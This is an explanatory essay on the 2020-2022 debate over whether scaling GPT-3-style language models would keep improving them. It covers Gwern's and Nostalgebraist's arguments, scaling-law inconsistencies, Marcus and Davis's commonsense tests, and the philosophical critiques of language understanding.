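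In 2020, Gwern had expected models to grow to trillions of parameters, but he revised that view when new scaling laws from DeepMind indicated that existing models had been trained on too little text for their size. He now predicted that dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, would not grow larger than Google's PaLM, and that developers would get further gains by fully training models of that size.

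He also made forecasts for the next two years and has since added bracketed notes on how several turned out. He called his most important error the belief that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which he held before ChatGPT came out. Another forecast, more directly about scaling, was that the largest image models would stop being fooled by adversarial examples, pictures subtly altered to fool them, without any special technique. In 2025 he marked that one "not yet proven" and noted that researchers had abandoned this work, partly because the field had turned to small models.

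## Nostalgebraist's case that GPT-3 was a disappointment

Gwern's enthusiasm was unusual at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he recalled much scoffing at the waste of training such a huge model for moderate gains on benchmarks. He summed up the mood of May 2020 with the title of an essay he had argued against at the time, Nostalgebraist's (2020) *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The essay combined two Tumblr posts from the days after the GPT-3 paper came out, and it criticized the paper more than the model. That summer Nostalgebraist compared the paper to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only that it scores about 100 on an IQ test when blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess at once.

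### A familiar result at a larger size

Nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 was a real advance because it showed how much a transformer (the type of network GPT-2 and GPT-3 both use) improves when made much bigger. By 2020 this was well known, and other groups had already trained models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. In his view, any of them deserved the name "GPT-3" as much as OpenAI's model did.

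One commenter asked Nostalgebraist what he would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. He said he would have expected lower loss, similar gains on benchmarks, and fine-tuned models still well ahead of prompted ones. All of this was true of GPT-3, but he gave the forecast after seeing the results and put no numbers in it. The commenter said this showed that Nostalgebraist had no concrete predictions beyond the trend continuing to some unknown degree. He was also, the commenter thought, confusing how useful a result is with how informative it is, since OpenAI wanted to know whether an existing method would keep working at an untried size. Nostalgebraist agreed that GPT-3 had confirmed a familiar but untested prediction.

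He conceded more when he reviewed the essay in late 2021. GPT-3 crossed a larger gap in scale than earlier models, and he now thought it valuable to know what happens across such a gap, "even if what happens is 'nothing especially novel.'" He withdrew his complaint about the name and his remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but admitted that he had treated this as settled when it wasn't.

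### Prompting against fine-tuning

His objection to the benchmark results has held up better. SuperGLUE is a set of eight language-understanding tests that researchers built because its predecessor had become too easy for transformers. Brown and colleagues gave 32 solved examples of each task to GPT-3 and compared it with fine-tuned models, including BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018 about 500 times smaller. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests and the average score across all eight.

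| Test | What the model must do | GPT-3, prompted | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a name missing from a news item | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to a claim | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
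| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| SuperGLUE average | | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

On average GPT-3 did slightly better than BERT-Large and much worse than the best fine-tuned model. On WiC it did no better than chance. Nostalgebraist compared the result to a ten-year-old math prodigy who has proved no theorems but can get a perfect score on the SAT in under ten minutes. He later called it an accidental argument against prompting.

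He built such systems for a living, and found that he got better results by spending a few days preparing labelled data for his exact problem than by anything he could do without it. Prompting also took time, usually gave worse results, and needed far more compute. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice and that OpenAI was only illustrating what the model could do. Soon afterwards OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers to use through prompts, and he admitted that this "blindsided" him. He was right about the scores in the table, but he hadn't recognized that people with no labelled data and no wish to train a model would accept lower scores.

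### What the fiftieth example adds

Nostalgebraist also doubted that the few-shot results showed learning. In a plot by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3's SuperGLUE score rose with the first example in the prompt and then, on his reading, stayed nearly flat as more were added. At first he missed a second plot, in which extra examples helped larger models more. He found that one more impressive, but he could not see that it meant much for language understanding in general.

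His best example is arithmetic, where the prompt contained 50 solved problems. If GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers, it might have learned ordinary addition from its training text. In that case the examples only showed that the task was addition, and it should not have needed 50 of them for that. Or it might have a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, in which case the examples matter, and it should also cope with a made-up arithmetic in which the plus sign means something else. He thought the second possibility would be remarkable in a language model and doubted that OpenAI believed it. The arithmetic tests used only the normal rules, so they could not show which was true.

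He was more impressed by an experiment that the paper covered only briefly. The researchers told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle", an invented word, means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Linguists use tests like this on young children. By his count, GPT-3 succeeded with all six words OpenAI tried. But OpenAI didn't test a larger sample or compare model sizes, though it had done so for about 40 other tasks that interested him less.

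Later evidence from translation supports him. A writer called janus investigated why GPT-3 translated French badly without examples. Nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) reports that GPT-3 often failed because it did not attempt the task, and instead wrote a blank line or another French phrase. Examples made it attempt a translation more often, but the translations it attempted seemed about equally good with or without them. This is what one would expect, since a model can't learn French from 100 sentence pairs. The puzzle in which GPT-3 removed random symbols from words fits his account less well. GPT-3 scored much higher with many examples than with one, although one example already makes that task fairly clear.

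### Flat curves under a smooth loss

The dispute about further scaling turned on an appendix to the GPT-3 paper, Appendix H, which gives the score of every model on every task. *Predictions for GPT-N* counts 63 benchmarks there, including sub-types, each with zero, one and several examples and for eight model sizes. In the comments under his essay, nostalgebraist sorted the few-shot curves into three groups:

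- He thought the curves for WiC, ReCoRD, ANLI, at least five of six reading comprehension tests and a few others had mostly flattened by 175 billion parameters, leaving a gap to fine-tuned models that further scaling seemed unlikely to close.
- BoolQ, CB and a pronoun test called WSC were so noisy that the gains from scale might be large or close to zero.
- COPA, many translation tasks, tests of completing a text, and the synthetic tasks such as arithmetic looked more encouraging.

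He contrasted this with loss, which fell smoothly up to the largest model. The table gives few-shot scores for four of the tasks, as rounded percentages. The BoolQ and CB scores differ slightly from those in the SuperGLUE table because they come from a different set of questions.

| Parameters | BoolQ | CB | ANLI, hardest round | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43 | 43 | 35 | 22 |
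| 350 million | 61 | 59 | 34 | 40 |
| 760 million | 62 | 54 | 35 | 63 |
| 1.3 billion | 64 | 70 | 36 | 57 |
| 2.7 billion | 70 | 68 | 33 | 78 |
| 6.7 billion | 70 | 61 | 34 | 79 |
| 13 billion | 70 | 66 | 35 | 81 |
| 175 billion | 78 | 82 | 40 | 86 |

The commenter who had asked for predictions suggested that a flat curve might mean either that this type of network is unsuited to the task or that the models are still too small to do it. The commenter listed eight cases where scores had been flat or noisy and then rose sharply, including BoolQ, CB, ANLI and arithmetic. Nostalgebraist replied that he had gone back to the graphs and could not distinguish the jumps from noise, and that the two of them read plots differently.

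CB has only 56 questions, so one answer moves the score by almost two points and the standard error is about six. Nostalgebraist is right about CB, because the scores vary about as much as they would by chance and the final jump amounts to nine more correct answers. BoolQ has 3,270 questions and a standard error below one point, so its rise from 70 to 78 is far too big to be chance. ANLI's hardest round has 1,200 questions, and its rise is probably real too, though it leaves GPT-3 only seven points above guessing. The largest model is also about 13 times the size of the one before it, while every earlier step is less than threefold, so even a steady trend would look like a jump at the end.

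The threshold explanation could therefore still be right, but the commenter had no way of telling which flat curves would eventually rise. On ANLI, nobody could have predicted the eighth model's score from the first seven, or whether a ninth would reach 45 per cent or 90.

Another reply was that the prompts were bad. Someone else in the thread reported that a GPT-3 user had closed half the gap on WiC by rewriting the prompt, with no further training. Janus later found that GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28 per cent of the time from a plain description and 50 per cent of the time with ten examples. When the request looked like Python documentation, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no examples. At least some of the flatness therefore came from OpenAI's wording. Nostalgebraist accepted this in his 2021 essay, which describes the paper's prompts for tasks such as WiC as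 severely suboptimal, and he made the unreliability of prompting part of his case.

The commenter thought Nostalgebraist's position was incoherent. Nostalgebraist was not surprised that better prediction improves benchmark scores, but he also thought prompted models would never catch up with fine-tuned ones on some tasks. He replied that transformers already know a great deal at small sizes and that fine-tuning is a good way to get at that knowledge, so he did not see what few-shot tests added. He compared himself to a dog owner who criticises a badly designed study of canine empathy and then has to deny believing that dogs lack empathy.

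Gwern thought the paper's implications for AI risk were obvious and accused nostalgebraist of feigning ignorance, which nostalgebraist denied. They never discussed how large a model would have to be to change either of their minds.

### Where the formulas contradict each other

The scaling laws contained a problem of their own, and nostalgebraist had made a good deal of it. Kaplan and colleagues had one formula for the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute, and another for the lowest loss any model can reach with a given amount of text. A third formula connects them, because it gives the amount of text D that a developer uses when spending compute C in the recommended way without repeating any text:

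L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

D = 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26

The recommended approach spends most new compute on a larger model, so the amount of text grows slowly. The table works out the consequences.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Text used (tokens) | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss possible with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
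| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 800 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the model would have to learn more from its text than the text formula allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the crossing point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that these figures could be ten times too high or too low. Calculating it from their rounded constants gives a figure closer to 100,000 petaflop/s-days, which is within that margin. In January 2020 they said the point was "still many orders of magnitude away". Four months later, GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute they had estimated and had about a sixth of the parameters.

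They thought the most obvious explanation was that the formulas stop working at or before the crossing. They also suggested a more interesting explanation, that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. Its loss, about 1.7 nats, would then be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is, and further scaling would achieve little.

In *the scaling inconsistency*, nostalgebraist set out a simpler explanation that OpenAI had later offered in a second paper. He compared a model to a machine extracting ore from a quarry. A larger model gets more out of each token the first time it sees it, and for small models, increasing the size is the way to lower the loss that takes the least compute. The recommended approach therefore stops training early, at a loss about 10 per cent above what the model would eventually reach. But the quarry holds a limited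 amount of ore. Once a model is large enough to come within 10 per cent of its final loss in a single pass through the text, making it larger still gains much less, and the developer needs more text. He read OpenAI's graph as showing that the full GPT-3 had roughly reached that point.

So the contradiction shows a limit of the formulas and of the advice to economise on text, not of the models. A developer who kept following the advice past the crossing would still see loss fall by about 5.5 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, instead of 11, and using more text would do better. Nostalgebraist said explicitly that none of this disproved the scaling hypothesis.

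He did expect text to run short. He estimated that GPT-3 had trained on about 238 billion tokens, not counting repeats, and put the whole of Common Crawl at 410 billion. He concluded that scaling on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3, and that a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from other material, such as images. But 410 billion was the size of OpenAI's filtered version, about one-eightieth of the raw archive by volume, so more text existed than he allowed for, although much of it was worse. Gwern replied that large specialised collections could help too. He thought the code-sharing site GitHub, with its discussions and bug reports in many languages, covered a good deal of the world. Nostalgebraist doubted that researchers could add such collections by hand and still get the breadth that a general crawl provides automatically. The second paper's explanation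 pointed in the right direction, since the researchers who corrected the laws in 2022 also called for more text.

### Scale as noise reduction

By 2021 nostalgebraist had a more general theory of what scale does. He agreed with the enthusiasts that loss would keep falling, that it might fall to the true unpredictability of text, and that a perfect text predictor would have a large share of human abilities. He disagreed that models were getting smarter fast enough for this to matter. He thought most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models, such as BERT and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and that larger models made the same abilities more reliable and easier to use but added no fundamentally new ones. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", automating routine language work without being smart in any way that GPT-2 was not.

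Nostalgebraist also argued that prompted tests understate what any language model can do. Researchers test a mouse's abilities by putting food at the end of a maze, which gives the mouse a reason to use them. Prompting gives a model no such reason, because training rewards it only for continuing text plausibly, including text by people who make mistakes. Prompted tests can also exaggerate the gains from scale, because a larger model is better both at the task and at guessing which task is intended, and readers tend to credit the whole improvement to greater skill at the task. He wanted researchers to test large models by fine-tuning them or by building them into systems that learn from rewards.

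His main example was BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3. If fine-tuning could bring it to GPT-3's level, then either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores showed, or scaling had failed badly. He wrote that no one knew which, but took this back before publishing because he had learned of P-tuning, in which researchers train a numerical version of the prompt instead of writing one by hand. The method had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. He knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3.

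He also checked OpenAI's claim that models with 100 million parameters identify every president as George Washington, while models with 3 billion get the order of presidents right. He gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and measured the probability they gave each next name. The smaller models rarely gave the right name a high probability, but often ranked it among the ten most likely. This supports his view that abilities appear gradually, though continuing a list that is common on the web is easier than answering a question about it.

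The way researchers calculate loss gives some reason to expect gradual improvement. Raising the probability of a correct token from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the loss on that token by as much as raising it from 50 to 100 per cent, so training rewards a model for becoming passable at everything before it excels at any one task. Nostalgebraist knew of one exception to gradual improvement, GPT-3's arithmetic. Before publishing, he added more from the preliminary results of BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. Its organisers had shown two tasks that improved smoothly and two that improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

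He also drew on his experience of reading tens of thousands of generated texts. One GPT-3 sample begins as a near-copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. Its plot summary then becomes incoherent. Dumbledore dies but later turns up in a hospital wing, and the text ends as a cheerful film review. In his experience, larger models wrote for longer before failing like this, but their failures were just as senseless. He predicted that GPT-4 would still make such mistakes, but less often.

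Gwern had measured the same improvement by how many poems he had to read to find one worth keeping. He read 50 to 100 with the largest GPT-2 and as few as three to five with GPT-3. Nostalgebraist didn't dispute the gain, but he thought the ratio obscured what kind of mistakes remained. A student who gets half the questions on a test right usually knows half the material, but a language model with the same score may know all of it and fail at random.

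### How small errors compound

Janus replied to the 2021 essay by accepting much of this and questioning whether a gain in reliability is really so banal. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. If the chance of an acceptable token is p each time, the chance of finishing is p¹⁰⁰:

| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance of completing 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% (about 1 in 38,000) |
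| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Users would say that the first model can't do the task and the third can, although only the error rate has changed. Janus added that in experiments with collaborators, larger models had been dramatically better at solving mathematics problems in several steps, while single-step accuracy had risen more gradually.

This argument was new to Nostalgebraist. He pointed out that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly with scale. He thought this was partly because an odd word seldom ruins a text, and partly because even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. The argument therefore matters only where scaling moves the error rate through the range in which the chance of completing the task changes quickly. He accepted that every task with many steps must have such a range, and suggested that this might explain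 the jump in arithmetic, if a network has to add in several internal steps that can each go wrong.

A model has an even chance of finishing a 100-step task if it makes errors on about 0.7 per cent of steps, and a 1,000-step task if it makes them on about 0.07 per cent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, provided that errors are independent and the model can't correct them. If it can notice and undo its mistakes, it can manage longer tasks at the same error rate.

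The two writers therefore disagree much less than the title of the 2021 essay suggests. Even if scale only reduces noise, it can turn a model that never finishes a day's work into one that usually does. Nostalgebraist's prediction that the result would be banal depends on errors falling too slowly for that, or on some errors that scale doesn't remove. The scaling laws cannot settle this, because they give the average loss per token, not the rate of mistakes that ruin a task.

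## Critics who held that size could not produce understanding

Nostalgebraist thought that larger models made the same kinds of mistake less often. Harsher critics thought the mistakes showed that the models lacked something no amount of text would supply. They granted that GPT-3 wrote more fluently than GPT-2, but didn't think fluency brought it closer to knowing what it was writing about.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded two AI companies, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, argued that size could not produce understanding in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of everyday stories and judged how it continued them. In one, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it.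 GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the host cuts the door in half with a table saw and removes the top half. A table saw is built into a bench, so it can't cut a door that is still standing, and most people would just tip the table on its side.

They argued that GPT-3 learns how words go with other words but nothing about the world. In their view, it wrote "You are now dead" because phrases like that often come after phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it", without working out whether grape juice is harmful. GPT-2 had shown the same weaknesses, so they concluded that a hundred times more input data had "helped, but only a bit". They thought more data would make GPT's language more fluent but would not produce "trustworthy intelligence".

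The first claim is about the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the second is a forecast about larger models. Both could turn out to be false, which makes this the most testable of the critical positions of 2020. But Marcus and Davis gave no error rate for either claim, and they ran their prompts only on GPT-3, so they could not measure how much it had improved on GPT-2.

### How they chose and scored the prompts

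Marcus and Davis (2020) published the results of all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He used about 80 prompts and ran nearly every one twice, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of the next token. One run used a temperature of zero, at which GPT-3 always picks the most probable token. The other used his preferred settings, with a temperature of 0.7, at which it sometimes picks a less probable one. Marcus and Davis marked a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

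They were right to call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult for current systems, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game answered sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so nobody can work out how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary prompts.

The successes are doubtful too. At temperature zero, GPT-3 put the drinker in hospital after bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and Marcus and Davis scored all three as successes. With grape juice, the drinker died. Since the only harmless liquid of the four got the worst ending, the wording of the story probably decided the outcome, rather than the liquid. I think the four stories together are better evidence for Marcus and Davis's explanation than the grape juice story alone, which is the only one of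 the four in the essay.

For two of the essay's stories, GPT-3 failed in one run and succeeded in another with different settings, and the essay printed the failure. In the first story, GPT-3 produced the table saw at temperature zero, but in the other run it had the host take the table apart, which counted as a success. In the second, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass at temperature zero, which also counted as a success, but in the other run the story wandered off to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

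### Bad prompts or missing abilities

Nostalgebraist, despite his doubts about GPT-3, thought this critique was even worse than Marcus's critiques of GPT-2. He agreed that the totals were meaningless, and thought the selection also made the individual results highly misleading. There could have been 100 unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. He also pointed out that if AI Dungeon had behaved exactly like GPT-3, every test on the list would have been a failure. The 71 successes therefore reflect the differences between the two systems as well as GPT-3's ability.

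Nostalgebraist also objected that the prompts were strange, so a model trained to continue text could reasonably continue them strangely. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold tomato soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because no one does that in a restaurant. Nostalgebraist replied that no one drinks soup with eyeglasses either. In one version of the grape juice story, the drinker stops because of the look on a brother's face, and Marcus and Davis objected that the brother had no reason to look concerned. Nostalgebraist asked how they could know that, since the passage reads like an extract from a longer story.

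This explains many of the failures, but not the one with the table saw or the one in which a baker finds dishwashing detergent on top of the flour and digs through it.

Gwern answered, as he did with other disappointing results, that a failed prompt doesn't prove a missing ability. He compared testing GPT-3 to surveying people. About 4 per cent of people who answer surveys will agree that lizard people rule the earth, and some will say they have had a fatal heart attack. We suspect that these people were bored, joking or confused by the question, not that they can't think. Gwern blamed most of GPT-3's errors on its short input limit, poor prompts, the way OpenAI split text into tokens, and chance in choosing the next token. He would consider whether language models could never do a task only after ruling these out.

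Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. In MIT Technology Review they reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice problem right when they turned it into a question with two possible answers, "dangerous" and "safe". This did not reassure them, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. One right answer out of two options is also weak evidence that GPT-3 knew anything about grape juice, since random guessing would be right half the time.

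Gwern and Marcus and Davis were partly answering different questions. Gwern wanted to know whether any prompt could bring out an ability, which matters for predicting what a better-trained model could do. Marcus and Davis wanted to know whether people could rely on the answers, which matters to anyone using the model they have. The failures Marcus and Davis found are good evidence that people could not rely on GPT-3, but much weaker evidence of what it might do with a better prompt.

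One of Gwern's own experiments shows how a failure could still count against a model. He looked at the probability GPT-3 gave to each answer on parity problems, which ask whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. It gave 0 and 1 almost exactly equal probabilities, however many solved examples he added. He took this to mean that GPT-3 was learning nothing from the examples. A model that has an ability but misreads the prompt should usually give the right answer at least a slightly higher probability. Marcus and Davis scored only the text that GPT-3 produced, so their results can't show whether it lacked an ability or misread the prompt.

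### Running the prompts again

In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong gave GPT-3 the prompts that Marcus had used a year earlier to show that GPT-2 couldn't follow a simple sequence of events. GPT-3 handled all of them well, and Gwern had already got the same result. This comparison directly tests the "only a bit" claim and suggests a larger gain. But it is biased, because prompts chosen for GPT-2's failures can show improvement but not decline. GPT-3 also failed at least one question Marcus had previously tried on GPT-2. Asked where your clothes are if you left them at the dry cleaner's and haven't picked them up, it wrote "I have a lot of clothes."

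Gwern's later account of AI Dungeon also suggests that the gain was larger. He wrote that the game always used GPT-2 for its first response to a custom prompt, to stop people from using it as a back door to GPT-3. If this was already true in August 2020, and Marcus and Davis judged the first responses, they had selected prompts that GPT-2 failed. GPT-3 then got nearly half of them right, so their list would be evidence that scale had helped a good deal. Without a record of the screening, nobody can check whether this happened.

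Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, disagreed with these critics. He argued that GPT-3's errors were linguistic mistakes that happened to correspond to factual ones, and he expected another tenfold increase in data to fix them.

Scott Alexander returned to the essay in 2022 and gave the current version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that it had failed. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that by testing only failures he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Their example of deterioration was a prompt about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Alexander's six prompts also included the table and the cigarette, and in 2020 GPT-3 had got each of them right at one of the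 two settings. Some of the improvement he saw could therefore have come from trying again.

Davis and Marcus then ran all 80 prompts on the newer version. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50 per cent, up from 45 per cent in 2020. They found the answers much less bizarre and the errors subtler, but saw only a slight improvement on a strict marking scale.

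However, the 2020 figure combines both settings, while in 2022 they used only a temperature of 0.7. The table separates the settings for the first 22 prompts in their lists and leaves out two 2020 runs that contained a typing error. In 2020 they ran one prompt only at temperature zero.

| Run | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
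| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The newer version did much better than GPT-3 had at the same temperature, but worse than GPT-3 had at temperature zero. The overall rise from 45 to 50 per cent therefore doesn't show how much the model had improved. GPT-3 did better on the later prompts in 2020, so the gap between its two settings may be smaller over the whole list. Davis and Marcus also marked strictly, scoring one answer as a failure although their only objection was its suggestion that a diner with soup should ask for a fork. In the juice stories, the newer version at least distinguished the liquids. The drinker tasted the bleach and spat it out, while the grape juice would "probably be fine".

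None of this tests scale directly, because the 2022 system was an updated GPT-3, not a larger successor. OpenAI might also have corrected well-known failures one by one, in which case rerunning published prompts would overstate the general improvement. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blogger described asking GPT-3 to explain a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. At first it gave various silly explanations, but later it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason. A fair test would need new prompts, chosen without looking at any model's answers, and a human error rate for comparison.

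### Whether text is enough

In an October 2020 Facebook post quoted by The Next Web (2020), Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling up language models to build intelligent machines with building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. He wrote that the aeroplanes might set altitude records, but reaching the moon would take "a completely different approach". In the same post, he wrote that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of such models, according to Futurism's *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3*.

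LeCun supported this with tests by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former colleagues helped found. In one, GPT-3 told a mock patient to kill themself. The result is a good reason to keep GPT-3 away from patients, but it doesn't show whether a model a hundred times larger would do the same. The comparison with aeroplanes also assumes the point in dispute. Aeroplanes can't reach the moon because their wings need air, and engineers knew this before anyone tried. To make the same argument about language models, a critic has to name something they need that more text can't provide.

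In July 2020 the blog Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short pieces by nine philosophers, including Zimmermann and Askell. Some of them thought they could name what a larger model would still lack. They disagreed about what a larger model would be able to do, even when they agreed about how OpenAI had built GPT-3.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, saw GPT-3 much as Alexander did, as a scaled-up GPT-2 with no major new technology. He nevertheless thought it was one of the most important AI systems ever produced, because it showed hints of general intelligence. One of his examples was letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" His fellow student Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles. GPT-3 did reasonably well on them without being trained to solve them,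 giving answers such as iijjll, though it was not as good as Copycat.

Chalmers argued that predicting text very well requires some of the capacities of general intelligence, so a mindless training process might produce them. He expected language models to have limits, for example in perception and action, but thought developers might overcome these by connecting the models to other mechanisms. He left open what GPT-4 would be like. His only forecast with a rough date was that human-level AI was "probably decades away". If it arrives sooner, he will have underestimated the kind of progress his own argument pointed toward.

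Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, denied that GPT-3 understood anything. She saw understanding as a lifelong social labour in which people build and repair the connections that hold their shared world together. She argued that no single performance, however clever, can amount to that, and that GPT-3 starts afresh from its data each time. In one essay on whether AI can be conscious, for example, it kept reversing its position because it was not trying to defend one. She expected the next, more powerful version to fail in the same way, since even GPT-3 "turned up to eleven" is not built to do this work.

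Her example implies that we can test whether a larger model keeps to one position throughout an essay. Her main claim is harder to test. She wrote that the obstacle for AI was understanding, not performance, so a larger model could write a perfectly consistent essay and still fail by her definition. She allowed that, in principle, something other than an animal's mechanisms could do the labour. A system that remembered its earlier work and kept revising it with people would therefore challenge her view more seriously than a better essay would.

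Amanda Askell, a philosopher who worked at OpenAI, wanted philosophers to make testable predictions about what models like GPT-3 could and couldn't do. She thought tasks that are easy for people but hard for the models would be especially interesting. She also argued that nobody could settle whether GPT-3 understood language without a more precise account of understanding. In her own test, GPT-3 picked up the rule of Roish, a language she had made up. She had begun to doubt that anyone could easily distinguish applying a rule to a new case from recombining old material. If she is right, the charge that GPT-3 only cuts and pastes is also hard to test.

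A reader of the symposium recommended a paper by two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which had just won a prize at the field's main conference. The reader summarised it as saying that models trained only on raw text, as GPT-3 was, will not show full language understanding. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually something outside language. They argue that a model can't learn this relation from raw text, however much it reads, because the text contains only the language.

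They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't work out a useful answer because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

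Bender and Koller's definition of meaning implies that a bigger model trained on the same kind of text is no closer to understanding, whatever it writes, so no test score could refute this part of their argument. The octopus story adds a testable prediction that such a system will fail when a useful answer depends on the world and its training text contained nothing similar. A model trained on raw text alone would refute this prediction if it reliably solved new practical problems.

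The story makes the prediction look more certain than it is, because the octopus overhears only two people. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, in which many people describe bears, sticks and weapons, so it encounters far fewer questions that are new to it. Arithmetic is also a hard case for the prediction, since a model can add two numerals correctly without knowing what anyone might want to count.

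Bender and Koller's argument covers only models trained on text alone. If a developer also trains a model on pictures, or on people's reactions to its answers, the model's successes and failures are not evidence for or against the argument.

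## How OpenAI, its rivals and investors read GPT-3

OpenAI's own researchers doubted that text alone would be enough. In the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that pretraining treats every token as equally important, even though some matter more than others. They thought a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, might have to act towards goals instead of only making predictions. A model trained without video or experience of the physical world also lacks a lot of context. They concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction", in which the text itself supplies the right answers, "is likely to hit limits". They suggested learning the model's goals from people, fine-tuning it with rewards, and adding images.

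Gwern had started from the same fact, that training weights every token equally, and reasoned that the last small gains in loss contain much of what people care about. The OpenAI researchers saw the equal weighting as a flaw to fix, and cited work that had improved results by focusing prediction on the names and things of interest.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, says that scaling "may eventually" run into the limits of the pretraining objective and "could already" be doing so, but it doesn't say how large a model would have to be to reach them. This is consistent with both Alexander's worry and nostalgebraist's disappointment. The paper makes firm claims only about the models OpenAI had trained and doesn't forecast how a model a hundred times larger would perform.

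"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reported that GPT-3 sometimes contradicted itself in long passages and had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" The paper suggested that GPT-3's near-chance scores on the comparison tests WiC and ANLI might come partly from reading text only from left to right, and that a model that also used the words after a gap might do better. If so, some of the flat curves that nostalgebraist complained about came from GPT-3's design, and a larger model of the same design would have the same problem.

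### A limitation becomes a product

The last item on the list that bears on scaling is cost. Brown and colleagues called models of this size "expensive and inconvenient" to run. Electricity is a small part of that cost, at a few cents per 100 pages generated. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a graphics chip of 2020 held a few tens of gigabytes, so running the model takes ten or more chips working together. Whoever runs it has to pay for those chips even when no one is sending prompts.

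On 11 June 2020, the day after Alexander's post, OpenAI (2020) announced a way to share that cost by selling access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' programs send text to OpenAI's computers and get a continuation back. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the models instead. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the models. The models were also so expensive to run, a weakness the researchers had listed in May, that only larger companies could have benefited from having them.

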